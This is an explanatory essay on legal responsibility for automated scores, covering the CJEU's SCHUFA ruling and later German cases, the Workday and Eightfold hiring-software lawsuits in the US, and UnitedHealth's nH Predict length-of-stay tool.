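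In Douglas County, both changed decisions led to more scrutiny of a family. Those parents could reasonably say the score had affected them, even though most teams disregarded scores.

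## A German credit score that the EU's highest court treated as a decision

German banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the applicant's score was too low, according to a court in Wiesbaden, whereas the caseworkers in Douglas County usually kept to their own view when a score conflicted with it. The banks' scores came from SCHUFA, a private credit agency that holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany, according to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. About 10,000 businesses use its assessments, including banks, mail-order firms, mobile phone companies and energy suppliers, according to tagesschau's December 2023 news report *SCHUFA-Score darf nicht maßgeblich für Bonität sein*.

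### A refused loan

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and explained in broad terms how it calculates scores, but it refused to disclose which facts it had used or how much each one counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its contractual partners, who made the actual decisions about contracts. These facts come from the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21, 7 December 2023).

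Her score was 85.96%, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). At the time, SCHUFA's basic score estimated how likely someone was to meet their financial obligations, from 0 to 100%. Whether 85.96% was enough for a loan depended on the lender's cut-off, which SCHUFA did not set.

SCHUFA's reply to OQ is the plainest form of the argument that a score only advises. OQ's legal rights depended on that argument, as well as who was to blame, because European law gives people extra rights against whoever makes an automated decision about them. If SCHUFA had made no decision, OQ could not use those rights against it.

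She complained in October 2018 to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, so her opponent was the state of Hesse, and SCHUFA took part as an intervener. The court asked the CJEU how to interpret the relevant European law. In such a case the CJEU leaves the facts and the final result to the national court, so it could not order anyone to lend OQ money or pay her damages.

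### The three conditions of Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The CJEU divided it into three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. There is a decision.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing, which can include profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.
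3. The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Although the article is worded as a right, the Court reads it as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human step in, give their own view and contest the result.

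SCHUFA argued that its automated score was not a decision and that the only decision about OQ was the lender's refusal. On that view, if a loan officer had considered her application before refusing it, the refusal would not have been solely automated, and Article 22 would not have applied to either SCHUFA or the lender.

### How the Court reached its answer

The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU relied on recital 71, an explanatory passage in the regulation, under which a decision "may include a measure" that significantly affects a person. The court concluded that the word is broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability.

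The second condition was easy to meet once the Court had accepted that the score itself could be the decision. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had described the calculation as automated in its question. The Court did not ask whether the bank's refusal was automated too.

On the third condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse credit "in almost all cases". It concluded that such a score significantly affects the applicant. The Court held that calculating a score is in itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit.

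In the formal answer at the end of the judgment, the Court instead requires that the third party "draws strongly" on the score, which sounds like a lower standard than a determining role. The case was in German, and German discussions of it use one word, *maßgeblich*, for the role a score must play.

The Court also considered what would happen if it accepted SCHUFA's view that the score was only a preparatory step and only the bank's act could be a decision. Companies could then get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The applicant would also lose her right to an explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to tell her how it had calculated her score, and the bank, which might have that duty, generally would not have the information.

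The argument about the gap in protection is the more convincing of the two. It is hard to call a probability a decision when the agency neither chooses the cut-off nor knows how much the applicant earns. Genicot, who welcomes the ruling, writes that strictly speaking SCHUFA takes no decisions about anyone. He also thinks the Court mixed up its first and third conditions, since it discussed the importance of credit under "decision" and the power of the score under "effects". The gap argument avoids this difficulty. Two companies had together produced a result that neither had to explain, and only SCHUFA could explain it.

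If a bank employee refuses nearly everyone with a low score, SCHUFA's score can therefore be an automated decision even though she makes the final one. But the Court did not hold that SCHUFA had refused the loan, and it did not excuse the bank. Huertas concludes that both the agency and a lender that relies substantially on its score need one of the three exceptions, so two organisations can each be responsible for a decision about the same loan.

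Under the judgment, scoring like SCHUFA's is unlawful unless an exception applies, and the Court left the Wiesbaden court to examine whether German law already provided one. The Wiesbaden judges doubted it, because the existing provision, section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, covered the use of a score but not its creation. Some reports made the judgment sound like a ban on deciding by score. For example, tagesschau wrote that companies may not decide solely on the basis of SCHUFA's automated assessment.

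### What refusal "in almost all cases" can prove

The finding about refusals resembles an agreement rate, so by itself it can't show how many of those applicants the banks would have refused anyway. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the Wiesbaden court also observed that a low score almost always led to refusal even when the loan otherwise looked worthwhile, which suggests that the score itself made a difference. That is the right comparison, because it concerns what banks would have done without the score. But the CJEU took the finding as given, and its judgment contains no lending data, so the case is much weaker evidence of how far a score changes outcomes than the trials in Dane County and Colorado.

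The legal test may not need anything stronger, because it concerns how much the bank relies on the score, which can differ from how much the score changes the outcome. A bank that automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off relies on the score completely, even for applicants a careful loan officer would also have rejected. It makes sense to let those applicants ask how the agency calculated the number. A court awarding compensation for a lost loan would also have to ask whether the applicant would otherwise have got it.

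### One score with thousands of users

The determining-role test makes a score's legal status depend on how someone else uses it. One bank may reject every applicant who scores below 90%, while another treats the score as one factor among many. On the Court's reasoning, SCHUFA has made a decision about the first bank's applicants but not the second's, although it did the same calculation for both.

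Genicot points out that this is hard to apply. The GDPR requires an agency to give people certain information before it processes their data, so SCHUFA would have to know in advance whether a score would count as a decision. But landlords, employers and insurers may later use the same score in ways nobody can foresee. He suggests treating every score a credit agency produces as a decision. American law already comes close to this in one respect, because it requires agencies to disclose a person's score, for a reasonable fee, together with the key factors that lowered it, however anyone later uses the score.

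Consumers can see even less of how a bank uses scores than SCHUFA can. In *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* (2025), vzbv, the German federation of consumer organisations, objects that people can't know which rules apply to their own score, because those rules depend on a company's internal procedures. The federation wanted the law to presume that scores play a determining role. A business that planned to give them less weight would have to demonstrate this to the credit agency before receiving any scores, and the agency would have to be able to justify the different treatment to consumers and regulators.

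That proposal would deal with much of SCHUFA's difficulty. SCHUFA can't watch a bank's loan officers, but it has a contract with the bank and can ask how the bank will use its scores before supplying them. It already knew something about its customers' intended uses. According to LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), a judgment of the regional court in Bayreuth, SCHUFA adjusted its basic score up or down for the customer's industry and the kind of deal planned. A bank might still describe its practice inaccurately, or change it later, but then SCHUFA could point to what the bank had told it.

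One good reason not to treat every score as a decision is that a lender may hardly look at it. The score then has little effect on the applicant, and applying Article 22 would regulate a piece of information as if it were a refusal. The Court's test at least focuses on how the lender actually uses the score. It also gives lenders a reason to change that practice, or at least to describe it differently. PayTechLaw advises businesses that don't want the score to have a determining role to demonstrate an overall assessment in which it plays only a supporting part, and suggests that documenting human involvement may help. However, a lender can document such an assessment without showing that it ever changed a result.

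### German courts disagreed about proof

The CJEU left national courts to decide whether a score had played a determining role. German judges then disagreed about what a claimant had to prove, according to PayTechLaw.

| Court | Date | What was enough, or missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig, regional court | 29 May 2024 | An abstract risk that scores determine decisions was enough | Ban on automated calculation and forwarding of scores |
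| Munich, higher regional court | 25 February 2025 | Specific proof was missing | Claimant lost |
| Bamberg, regional court | 26 March 2025 | Commercial use of the score and letters from banks were enough | Ban on producing and passing on the claimant's score by purely automated means; €1,000 in damages |
| Bayreuth, regional court | 29 April 2025 | Evidence of particular refusals, with a presumption that SCHUFA failed to rebut | €3,000 in damages for several violations |
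| Nuremberg, higher regional court | 24 June 2025 | Specific proof was missing | Claimant lost |

The Bayreuth court presumed that the score had been decisive and gave SCHUFA the chance to show otherwise. It reasoned that companies pay for the scores, and that in highly automated mass lending it would be very unusual for a bank to receive a negative result and lend anyway. The court accepted that other factors could matter more for a large loan. SCHUFA said it would appeal against all three regional court judgments.

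The higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg answered that the CJEU had established no such presumption. They also pointed to German rules that require lenders to consider an applicant's income, assets and collateral. SCHUFA has no information about income, as dpa-AFX's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* notes, so a lender that follows these rules must look at more than the score.

A lender's duty to consider income is a fair objection to the idea that scores decide everything, but it doesn't show that income ever got a loan for an applicant with a low score. If a bank first rejects everyone below a cut-off score, it considers income only for the remaining applicants. There is also dispute over how strictly the duty applies to very small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers, where a company is least likely to have a person study the file.

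Lower courts did not always side with consumers, and a person's chance of getting an explanation depended partly on where they sued. OLG Bamberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 21.01.2026* (2026) records that the regional court in Würzburg dismissed a claim about automated scoring in July 2025. Presse Augsburg's *Bundesgerichtshof hebt Urteil zu Schufa-Auskunftspflichten auf* reports that in the four cases that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, regional courts had rejected the claims and the higher regional court in Dresden had partly upheld them.

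### The Federal Court's presumption

The Federal Court of Justice ruled on those four cases on 21 October 2026. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it had calculated their scores and had found its answers inadequate. The Dresden court had ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how heavily it weighted the most important criteria. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the Federal Court overturned these judgments because the Dresden court had not established that a score had significantly affected any of the four. The Dresden court must now hear the cases again.

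The Federal Court did make this easier to prove. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Wann Sie eine Erklärung für Ihren Score verlangen können*, a claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time, such as refusing a loan or a tenancy. Courts will then presume that the decision depended substantially on the score. The judges corrected several higher regional courts that had demanded more proof.

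A claimant can meet this requirement with two documents. The copy of personal data that SCHUFA must provide on request can show who received a score and when, and a letter or email can show the refusal. SCHUFA can still rebut the presumption, according to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*, an article for people in debt. To do so, SCHUFA would presumably need evidence from the company that refused the contract, which it can get more easily as a business partner than a rejected customer can.

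The presumption will sometimes be wrong. In Dane County, 173 defendants got cash bail after the judge saw a recommendation to impose it. Under a rule like the German one, a court would presume that the recommendation had been decisive for all of them, and would be mistaken about roughly 145.

In a dispute about explanations, it is acceptable to presume wrongly that a score led to a refusal, because SCHUFA then only has to do some extra work to explain a score that changed nothing for the customer. Without the presumption, people who lost a loan because of a score could seldom find out how SCHUFA had calculated it. A false presumption would matter more in a claim for compensation, where it would make SCHUFA pay for refusals that its score hadn't caused. The four claimants wanted information and the repayment of legal costs, so the Federal Court's ruling doesn't settle what someone has to prove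 to recover the value of a lost loan.

SCHUFA welcomed the ruling as confirmation of its practice. But the Federal Court also considered SCHUFA's 2023 answers inadequate if the Dresden court finds that the claimants were entitled to an explanation. Martin Baumann of the privacy organisation noyb told the Berliner Morgenpost that making people show significant harm first would gradually erode their right to information (Berliner Morgenpost's *Experte sagt, was die BGH-Entscheidung für Verbraucher bedeutet*). In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, the lawyer Hubrig (2026) approves of the presumption but similarly objects that people can examine the weighting only after they have lost the loan or the flat.

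The GDPR's text partly supports the judges. Its right of access mentions the logic of automated decisions "referred to in Article 22", so a person without such a decision has a weaker claim to that information. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court called this reading settled case law in a June 2026 ruling, published by gesetzefinden.at (2026), and accepted that a score can count as such a decision if it plays a determining role in what a third party decides. The practical objection still stands, because a person who finds a mistake in the calculation before applying for a flat may get the flat, but probably won't if they find it afterwards.

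### A new law on scoring

Germany's legislature has written a new legal basis for scores, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. A draft had its first reading in May 2024 but stalled when the governing coalition collapsed. The government later revived the plan, and the provision takes effect on 20 November 2026. Credit agencies will then have to disclose, on request, every score they calculated for a person in the previous twelve months, the data they used and the criteria that most influenced the score, according to inSüdthüringen's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?*.

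Commentators disagree about whether the new duty will still apply only after a refusal. Reuters reports that it applies even when a score has no negative consequences for a loan or tenancy. Hubrig argues that the provision follows the GDPR, so the score must still play a determining role in the decision.

The disagreement arises because the CJEU allowed member states to authorise automated decisions under Article 22 but limited their power to add conditions to other processing by private companies. vzbv concluded in 2025 that Germany could regulate only scores that play a determining role. If that is right, SCHUFA or another agency could argue that the new duty doesn't cover a score to which a lender gave little weight, and courts would again have to decide whether the score was determining. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) calls section 37a the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring,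 but notes that individuals will continue to enforce their rights under the GDPR.

Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, objected for a different reason. It argued in February that the CJEU had dealt only with scores supplied by outside agencies and that there was no good reason for the draft to go further. It also opposed a complete ban on using addresses in scores. The older law had allowed address data if it was not the only data used and the person had been told about it. Consumer groups saw the ban as a matter of fairness, because someone who always pays on time can get a worse score if their neighbours don't.

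European law may change as well. On the day of the Federal Court's ruling, the member states' governments agreed a position on simplifying the EU's rules on data protection, privacy and cyber reporting, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position is not yet law. Any new wording of Article 22 would matter a great deal in Germany because the Federal Court's presumption is based on its interpretation of that article, and section 37a relies on the article's exception for national law.

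### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA also introduced a new score on 17 March 2026, based on 12 criteria instead of about 250 pieces of data, Huertas reports. The criteria include the age of a person's oldest credit card, recent credit enquiries and any payment problems. Each criterion earns points, which people can add up themselves, to a maximum of 999. SCHUFA gives no score to anyone with an unresolved payment problem.

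Someone who has never had such a problem gets 264 points for that criterion, while someone who has just settled one gets 100, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. Two years after paying off a debt, a person still has 112 fewer points than an otherwise identical person who never fell behind. OQ could not have worked out anything like this from the figure "85.96%".

SCHUFA's new score is the same for all industries, and consumers can see it. Previously, SCHUFA showed people a general score but sold separate ones to banks, retailers and phone companies. Only about a quarter of the companies using those industry scores had switched by March 2026, and the old system will run until the end of 2028. Many refusals in the next two years may therefore still be based on a score that the applicant can't recalculate.

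People also can't tell from the published points how SCHUFA arrived at them. According to Hubrig, two German news organisations revealed in July 2026 that SCHUFA kept an archive of millions of outdated records, which it used to train its models but left out of the data it disclosed to consumers. SCHUFA replied that it needed the records to develop its scoring scientifically, and in October it announced it would give people information about the archive.

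An applicant also can't tell from her score what a lender will do. If she has 700 points, she doesn't know whether a particular bank requires 650 or 750, or whether it would accept a lower score because she earns a good salary. Only the bank can tell her. vzbv wants any company that refuses a contract or offers worse terms because of a score to tell the customer what the score was, who calculated it and what part it played in the decision.

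## Hiring software and the claim that the employer decides

OQ knew that SCHUFA had given her a score, but someone who applies for a job online may never learn that software has scored her application. American job applicants have sued two companies that make such software. One of them, Workday, argues that employers make the hiring decisions. The suit against the other, Eightfold AI, relies on a law that may apply regardless of who makes those decisions.

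### How a low rank can end an application

Workday sells employers a platform that collects and sorts job applications. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, uses AI to pick out the skills in a job posting and in an applicant's CV, then rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday says employers can switch the feature off or ignore it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Eightfold's software builds profiles that describe traits such as teamwork or introversion and predict a person's future jobs, then condenses the profiles into scores, as Jacobs reports in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*.

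An applicant with a low score can be rejected without anyone reading the application. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, and a recruiter reads the applications in order of score until she has ten people to interview. She stops after 60, and when she closes the vacancy, the system rejects the other 340. She was free to read those applications too, but she stopped before reaching them, so she neither accepted nor overrode their scores.

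Without scores, she might have read the first 60 applications to arrive and left just as many unread. The scores change whose applications she reads, and this matters most if they tend to rank one group lower. If 100 of the 400 applicants are over 40 and the order has nothing to do with age, she will read about 15 of their applications. If the scores put only 6 of them in the top 60, she will read about nine fewer applications from people over 40, even if she judges every application she reads fairly.

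Hiring systems can also apply filters, which automatically reject anyone who doesn't meet a requirement such as holding a driving licence. The employer usually sets these requirements, while the vendor designs the method that turns a CV into a score.

### Mobley's complaint

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a finance degree and experience in IT support and customer service. He has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's platform and was rejected every time. One job, at Hewlett Packard, had much the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

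In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Each employer had seen only a small part of the pattern, and a single rejection proves very little. Workday replied that it provided software that helped customers screen applicants and was not an employment agency, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case.

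Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but allowed Mobley to amend it. The law firm Proskauer (2024) reports that she found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" Mobley was calling discriminatory. If employers set up and use the same software differently, any discrimination might come from them rather than from Workday. Mobley filed an amended complaint the next month, with more detail about his applications and three theories of why employment law should cover a software company.

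### Why a software company might count as an employer's agent

Lin accepted one of these theories in July 2024. Her reasoning, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), has four steps:

1. Federal laws against discrimination in employment apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include any agent of an employer.
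2. A separate company can be liable as an agent if an employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as hiring or firing.
3. Rejecting applicants, or choosing which of them go on to an interview, is part of hiring.
4. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated this function to its software, which recommended some applicants and rejected others.

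The fourth step separates Workday from most software companies. Lin wrote that if an employer sorts workers by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in determining whom to hire. The same is true of a company whose email program delivers the rejections. Workday's software, as Mobley describes it, does more than apply the employer's criteria.

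Under this test, who supplied the criteria matters more than whether a machine applied them. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that nobody read Mobley's application, and Lin treated it as a sign of automation. But a filter written by the employer would have worked just as fast, and Workday would then be in the same position as the spreadsheet's maker. Candidate Skills Match is harder to classify because the employer writes the job posting, but Workday's model determines which words in a CV count as a match.

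Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a human agent. She cited a 1982 appeals court decision about a company that used tables to calculate retirement benefits for an employer's workers, which led to higher payments for men. Under Workday's argument, that company could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program to do the same calculation.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to exclude everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employer would succeed only if the employer knew about the design. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent. The CJEU had identified a similar gap when SCHUFA calculated the score and a bank used it.

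This gap is narrower for Mobley's remaining claims. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever anyone intended. An employer can be liable for that without knowing how its software works. The difficulty for applicants is practical, since they would have to find the pattern in each employer's records separately.

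The agent theory doesn't excuse employers either. Lin quoted the Supreme Court's view that employers can't avoid their responsibilities by delegating a discriminatory programme to someone else. The theory adds a second responsible party, contrary to the advisory argument's premise that only whoever makes the final decision is responsible.

Workday's best legal objection relies on a 1993 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The court held that individual supervisors are not personally liable as their employer's agents. Workday argued that the word "agent" therefore makes employers liable for their agents but doesn't make the agents liable themselves. Lin ruled that Workday had raised this too late, and added that the earlier decision was about individual employees, whom their employer controls closely. The Ninth Circuit had not decided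 whether an outside company can be liable, so it might still disagree with her.

### Rulings on pleadings and procedure

No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a complaint, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. The lawyer Heather Bussing calls such a motion "basically a legal 'So what?'" (Bussing, *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). Some accounts present allegations as findings. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* reports that Lin held that Workday acted as an agent. A few sentences in her 2024 order read that way, but they all rest on what Mobley alleged.

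Mobley's record is enough to start a case but would be weak proof on its own. Suppose a qualified applicant gets past the first stage in 2% of applications, and each result is independent. About 13% of such applicants would fail 100 times in a row without any discrimination. Among the millions of people who use the platform, many will have records like his by bad luck. To win, he needs figures showing that the software gives worse results to a protected group and that more of its members lose the chance of a job because of this.

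### The age-discrimination collective

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite others to join his claim of age discrimination. The group, called a collective, covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". A person qualifies only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and did not recommend hiring them. The software must also have either passed that result to the employer or rejected the person automatically.

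Workday argued that nobody could belong to this group because it does not recommend applicants, screen them out or predict their success. Lin pointed to Workday's own website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations", and to the bands that Candidate Skills Match assigns. She wrote that someone with a "low" match could count as having been denied a recommendation, and she told the two sides to work out whether any other match below "strong" would also count. Workday seemed to be arguing that software does not recommend if it can't reject people without some participation by the employer. Lin answered that Mobley's claim covers taking part in a decision as well as making it alone.

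She also held that members of the collective don't have to show that they would have got a job. To get a court order stopping the practice, they need to show only that they had to compete on unequal terms and intend to apply through Workday again. Their qualifications could matter later if they ask for money.

According to Lin, whether the system disadvantages older people is the same question for the whole group, however much weight each employer gives its recommendations. That is a good reason to hear the claims together, but the weight must matter at some point. If the software gave older applicants lower scores and no recruiter ever looked at those scores, the applicants competed on the same terms as everyone else.

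The decision was preliminary, and its only direct effect was a notice inviting people to join the collective. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* describes the bar for such a decision as low. After the two sides exchange evidence, Workday can ask Lin to break up the collective. Workday told her that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period covered, including applications that no AI had scored. In July 2025 she extended the collective to people scored by HiredScore, a product Workday had bought, and in December she approved a plan for sending the notices. By April 2026 there were thousands of plaintiffs, according to Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026).

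### The orders of 2026

Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law lets only employees, not applicants, bring this kind of claim. Lin disagreed in March 2026. She did dismiss some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

On 22 June Lin let most of the amended claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs could sue under California law even if they lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, because they alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Workday had argued that its liability under that law should depend on its customers' liability. Lin relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision to hold that an agent is directly liable for its own part in activities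 that the law regulates. If she is right, Workday can't defend itself under California law merely by showing that no particular employer is liable.

In June, Lin allowed the plaintiff Jill Hughes to pursue an amended version of the disability claim that Lin had dismissed in March. Hughes alleges that hiring software can use medical leave, or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery, as a sign of illness. Lin dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a new theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add them. The June order decided only which claims could continue, although ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* described it as a ruling that a court would hear a class action.

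In early July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the question of age discrimination against applicants, and the exchange of evidence continued, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). On 1 October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the suits against Workday and Eightfold as tests of two theories of liability.

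Applicants may have to pursue such claims with little help from the federal government. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, supported Mobley in 2024 and cited guidance on hiring algorithms that it later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to scale back disparate-impact enforcement. Law360 discusses this change in *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

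### Applicant scores as consumer reports

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in a California state court in January 2026. Both had applied for jobs through web addresses that contained "Eightfold.AI", and neither got an interview. They say that Eightfold's software scored applicants from 0 to 5 and that employers often discarded low-ranked candidates before anyone looked at their applications. They don't claim that the scores were biased. Kistler told the New York Times that she thinks she deserves to know what's being collected about her, Mondaq reports.

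They claim that Eightfold's scores and profiles are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers not only credit reports but also reports about people's characteristics that employers use in hiring. If the claim succeeds, Eightfold would have had to make sure that applicants knew about the reports and authorised them, and to get certifications from employers. The National Law Review's *Scoring Applicants?* (2026) explains that applicants would also have been entitled to see and correct the information before an employer acted on it.

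Under the Act, an employer that intends to reject someone "based in whole or in part" on a consumer report must first give that person a copy. Because of the words "in part", there is no need to ask whether the score or the recruiter decided. If a recruiter reads an application carefully, doubts that the applicant has enough experience, and rejects him partly because his score is 2, the applicant should have seen the report first, even though she made the decision and may have had good reasons for it. A German applicant would have to argue that the score had played a determining role.

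An employer can still say that it didn't use the report. That is a weak defence if a recruiter stopped after 60 applications and says she took no action based on the scores of the other 340, because the scores put those applications below the point where she stopped. Eightfold's status is a separate question that depends on what information the company assembles and for what purpose.

The Act lets employers use a low score, even one that makes little sense. A right to correct the report helps an applicant whose profile lists a job she never had, but it doesn't help if her profile is accurate and still produces a score of 2. The plaintiffs don't need to prove bias, and the damages could be large. Damages for a wilful violation are between $100 and $1,000, so one such violation for each of a million applicants would total between $100 million and $1 billion.

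Eightfold denies the allegations and told Reuters that it uses only information that candidates provide or employers share, and does not "scrape social media and the like". That could help it in court. The National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) suggests that Eightfold might rely on an exemption for information about a company's own dealings with the consumer, or argue that it doesn't assemble information to supply reports to others. The plaintiffs could reply that a prediction of success is new information, even if it is based entirely on the applicant's CV. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that such scores are probably consumer reports, but it withdrew this guidance under the Trump administration.

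### What recruiters' records could show

Workday told ITPro that its tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else" and that customers keep full control. It also said that its technology looks only at job qualifications, not at traits such as race, age or disability. A system that looks only at qualifications can still disadvantage older people, for example if it gives more weight to skills that mostly recent graduates list.

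The claim that the employer decides fits badly with Workday's advertising, which promised to shorten hiring by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". A vendor that advertises this way encourages employers to leave the sorting to the software, but the advertising doesn't show what any employer did. If automatic rejection requires some participation by the employer, that could mean a recruiter clicking on each application or someone choosing a setting once for thousands of them.

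Records could settle this. The software's settings would show who wrote the rule behind each automatic rejection. Scores for older and younger applicants with similar qualifications would show whether the software treats them differently. If it doesn't, the age claim should fail even if nobody reads low-scoring applications. If it does, the next question is which applications recruiters opened, in what order, and how long they spent on each before rejecting it.

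If recruiters opened 90% of applications with a "strong" match and 5% of those with a "low" one, most people with low scores would have had no human review. But we still wouldn't know how many of them would have got an interview without the scores, because a careful recruiter might have rejected most of them too. To find out, an employer could hide the bands for a random half of its vacancies and compare who gets interviews. If Workday keeps a finer score behind the bands, researchers could also compare applicants just below the line between "fair" and "good" with those just above it, as Cowgill did with the COMPAS labels. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools, but an audit of scores alone doesn't cover how recruiters used them.

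Mobley can't see any of these records without the court's help. Workday stores the applications, can see which customers have switched on AI features, and has confirmed that it can look up an applicant's match result with the customer's consent. Without that consent or a court order, its contracts bar it from reading applicants' personal data. The files may not include age, but Lin expects that graduation year can often be used instead.

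## A health insurer's prediction of how long patients need care

Patients suing the American insurer UnitedHealth have got further than Mobley in obtaining a company's records. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined staff who worked with a prediction tool called nH Predict.

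The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. They claim UnitedHealth stopped paying for their care because the tool predicted they would no longer need it. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps with planning and that doctors decide when coverage ends.

### From an estimate in days to an end date

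nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a company that began reviewing care after hospital stays for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019 and that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). Among other things, it estimates how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. The score in this case is a number of days.

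Like a probability, the estimate describes a group. If it is the median stay for similar patients, half of them stayed longer. Some patients in the group presumably left because an insurer had stopped paying, so past stays are an imperfect record of how much care people needed.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes what happens after the tool has made its estimate:

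1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to help choose a date for reviewing the patient's case.
2. By that date, the coordinator collects the patient's records from the facility.
3. The coordinator either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director, who is a doctor. Coordinators can't refuse coverage themselves.
4. The medical director decides whether the patient still meets Medicare's conditions.

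If the doctor decides that the patient does not need more care, the insurer sends a notice that coverage is ending. The patient can then leave, pay for the care or appeal.

So even on the company's account, the estimate affects when someone considers whether to stop payment. This doesn't have to harm anyone. An early estimate gives the coordinator time to arrange home care or order safety equipment, and a patient reviewed on day 16 may get approval for another two weeks. Whether she gets it depends on how free the coordinator and the doctor are to depart from the estimate.

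### UnitedHealth's position and the Medicare rule

UnitedHealth maintains that only medical directors refuse coverage, that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient, and that they don't rely on nH Predict. About 122 of these directors work for naviHealth, alongside some 2,000 coordinators. The company also says its medical directors have *never* relied on the tool to refuse care before a stay begins. Its memorandum does not use the word "never" about decisions to end a stay already under way, the decisions an estimated length of stay would be most likely to influence.

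Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled care every day and in practice can get it only there. The test depends on the patient's own needs, not on how long similar patients stayed. In April 2023, the federal Medicare agency published a rule requiring Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from the individual's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Its February 2024 guidance allows insurers to use an algorithm to predict a length of stay, but not to end care based on that prediction alone. The agency later proposed a separate provision on AI but left it out of the final rule it issued in April 2025.

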